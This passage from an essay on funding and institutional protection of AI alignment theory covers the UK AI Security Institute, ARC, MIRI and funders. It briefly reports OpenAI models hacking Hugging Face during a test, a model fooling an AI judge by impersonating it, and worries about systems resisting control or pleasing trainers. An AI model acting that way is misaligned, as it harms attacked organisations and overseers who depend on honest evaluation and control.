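Grants can also continue after the people who set them up leave. Irving and Pfau have left the institute, but the researchers it funds still have their money. For example, the theorist Vanessa Kosoy and her team have support until about the end of 2027 from the UK institute, the British research agency ARIA and Open Philanthropy, according to *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). If one of these funders lost interest, the others might continue.

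However, a public grant restricts what a theorist can work on. The AI Security Institute judged applications partly on relevance, feasibility and "actionability", and worked with 101 shortlisted applicants to clarify how their research would lead to results. Good mathematicians can often explain why a problem matters, but someone who only suspects that an obscure question will prove important would find this harder and might do better with a sympathetic donor.

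### Ministers, testing and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute served three Prime Ministers in its first three years, and none closed its theory programme. But the government had expected a second round of grants in 2026, and according to a later notice on the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely that year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants, which may well include theory, but they are too uncertain for researchers to plan a five-year project around.

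Distance from ministers doesn't remove this problem. The Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, is outside the ministries, but the government is its biggest funder and demanded a change of direction. Its chief executive resigned in September 2025 after that demand and a staff revolt, according to The Guardian's *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025). The dispute shows how much influence the government has over a formally separate body it funds, although it was not about alignment theory.

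Testing also competes with theory for senior people's time. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving estimated that his technical advising was at first about 80% on safety cases and 20% on broader questions, such as how to test models, but later only 20% on alignment and 80% on broader work. The institute's leading theorist therefore had less time for theory. This doesn't prove that the institute lost interest in it, because Irving had become chief scientist in the meantime, and chief scientists usually have to cover more subjects.

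AI companies can offer several times the institute's salaries. Some people accept lower pay because they value the work, but they may not do so indefinitely. A government can also silence its own experts, as US officials reportedly did when they ordered a stop to publishing model evaluations. That order did not cover theory, and the British government is not known to have blocked any of its institute's proofs.

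Public bodies aren't free of commercial ties either. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, which helps fund the Alignment Project. He resigned in September 2026 after taking a job at Anthropic and after an MP had raised concerns about a conflict of interest (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)). There is no sign that his move affected any grant, but it suggests that Britain's public funders and the AI companies recruit from the same small group of people.

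On this record, government grants appear to protect theory better than government jobs do. A researcher with a signed grant is fairly safe from a Whitehall reorganisation for a few years, while a theorist on the institute's staff may have to change the week's priorities because of a minister or a new model.

### Whether people and their funders matter more

Perhaps the type of institution matters little, and theory continues wherever a determined researcher finds a patient funder. Irving kept working on debate when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK institute. Christiano left OpenAI to do theory and founded an organisation for it. Superalignment fits this pattern too, if Kahn's sources are right that the team depended on Sutskever's standing.

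If theory depended only on who worked at an institution, Christiano should have produced it in government too, yet his known work there was on testing. He may have wanted a change, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but his duties are a simpler explanation. Theory also continued after its best-known advocates left. DeepMind kept working on debate without Irving, and ARC seems to have developed much of its current approach while Christiano was in government and Jacob Hilton was leading its research. An institution can evidently keep a programme going if it has more than one person who can lead it.

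Funders have a stronger claim, because theorists need an income to keep working. But the gifts to MIRI show that donors may support an organisation without protecting its theorists, and Demski's search for money shows how much research time a theorist can lose without an employer. Funding from several sources, as in Kosoy's case, seems safer than relying on one rich donor or one ministry, though the sources aren't completely independent. Moskovitz's fortune also pays for much of Open Philanthropy's work, so theorists who apply to different American funders may still depend on him.

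The UK institute will provide a better test. Irving has left but wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would stay on as an adviser and was eager to persuade others to join. If the institute hires senior theorists and continues to publish proofs in 2027, its protection of theory did not depend on him, but if the work moves with him and Pfau to their new nonprofit, it depended more on the people than on the institute.

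### Short timelines and automated research

Decades of protection matter little if the important decisions come in the next few years. Christiano told BetaKit there was a real chance that, within 6 to 18 months, there would be AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they resisted control. Unless politics slows AI down, he doubts he will be doing relevant research in five to ten years. If he is right, a theorist needs fast funding more than a permanent post. The UK fund took about half a year from launch to its first awards, which would be a large part of the time left.

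Some people conclude from short timelines that theory isn't worth protecting. MIRI's leaders decided that technical research would probably come too late and that people should try to stop the race instead. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* asked what a pause would be for if nobody used it to solve the problem. A MIRI representative replied that MIRI still supported some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations.

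Christiano started from similar worries and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimated a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks they could all fail together. Models might learn to please their trainers however the training is set up, people might be unable to recognise harmful actions even when someone points them out, and better tests might reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix. He expects that other researchers could then gain months or years, not decades, and would spend much of that time on emergencies. He therefore wants people to do as much of the thinking as possible in advance.

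Christiano also rejects the idea that theorists should wait to see how current methods fail. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He argues that a model that attacked a government would be doing much the same thing on a larger scale, so waiting would teach researchers little new. This is the weakest part of his argument, because experiments have already surprised debate theorists. For instance, few people would have predicted that a model would learn to fool an AI judge by impersonating it.

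Timelines can't fully explain the disagreement. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was nine years until human-level AI, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Christiano worried about a much shorter period and still thought theory worth doing. The difference is that he believed in his programme and expected to learn within 6 to 12 months if it was failing, while MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in theirs. A theory programme that can fail quickly is easier to justify under short timelines than one that needs 20 years.

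AI systems may also take over much of the theorists' work. Christiano told BetaKit that AI had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics over the previous month. *Returning to ARC* advertises for someone to lead the automation of ARC's research. If AI systems can prove theorems about debate, a government doesn't need to keep a large team of mathematicians in secure jobs for years.

People would still need to decide which theorems matter. A proof-checking program might have caught the error in the first prover-estimator theorem, but someone had to choose a better definition of stability and judge whether real arguments would meet it. Christiano expects that AI may stay bad at this kind of conceptual work for a while, producing "slop" that looks good in the short term. Buhl and her colleagues gave a similar warning about automated safety research. A few experienced theorists may therefore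 become more valuable, because they will have to judge far more proposed results than they could produce themselves.

Automation would also make theory more expensive. ARC's automation lead will have to secure access to models and computing power, and the Alignment Project already offers its researchers computing credits. Company laboratories have the advantage because their theorists may be able to use new models before outsiders can.

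The UK institute's access to new models is uncertain. News reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Theorists in London could still use publicly released models, but theorists at the companies might be able to use them several months earlier.
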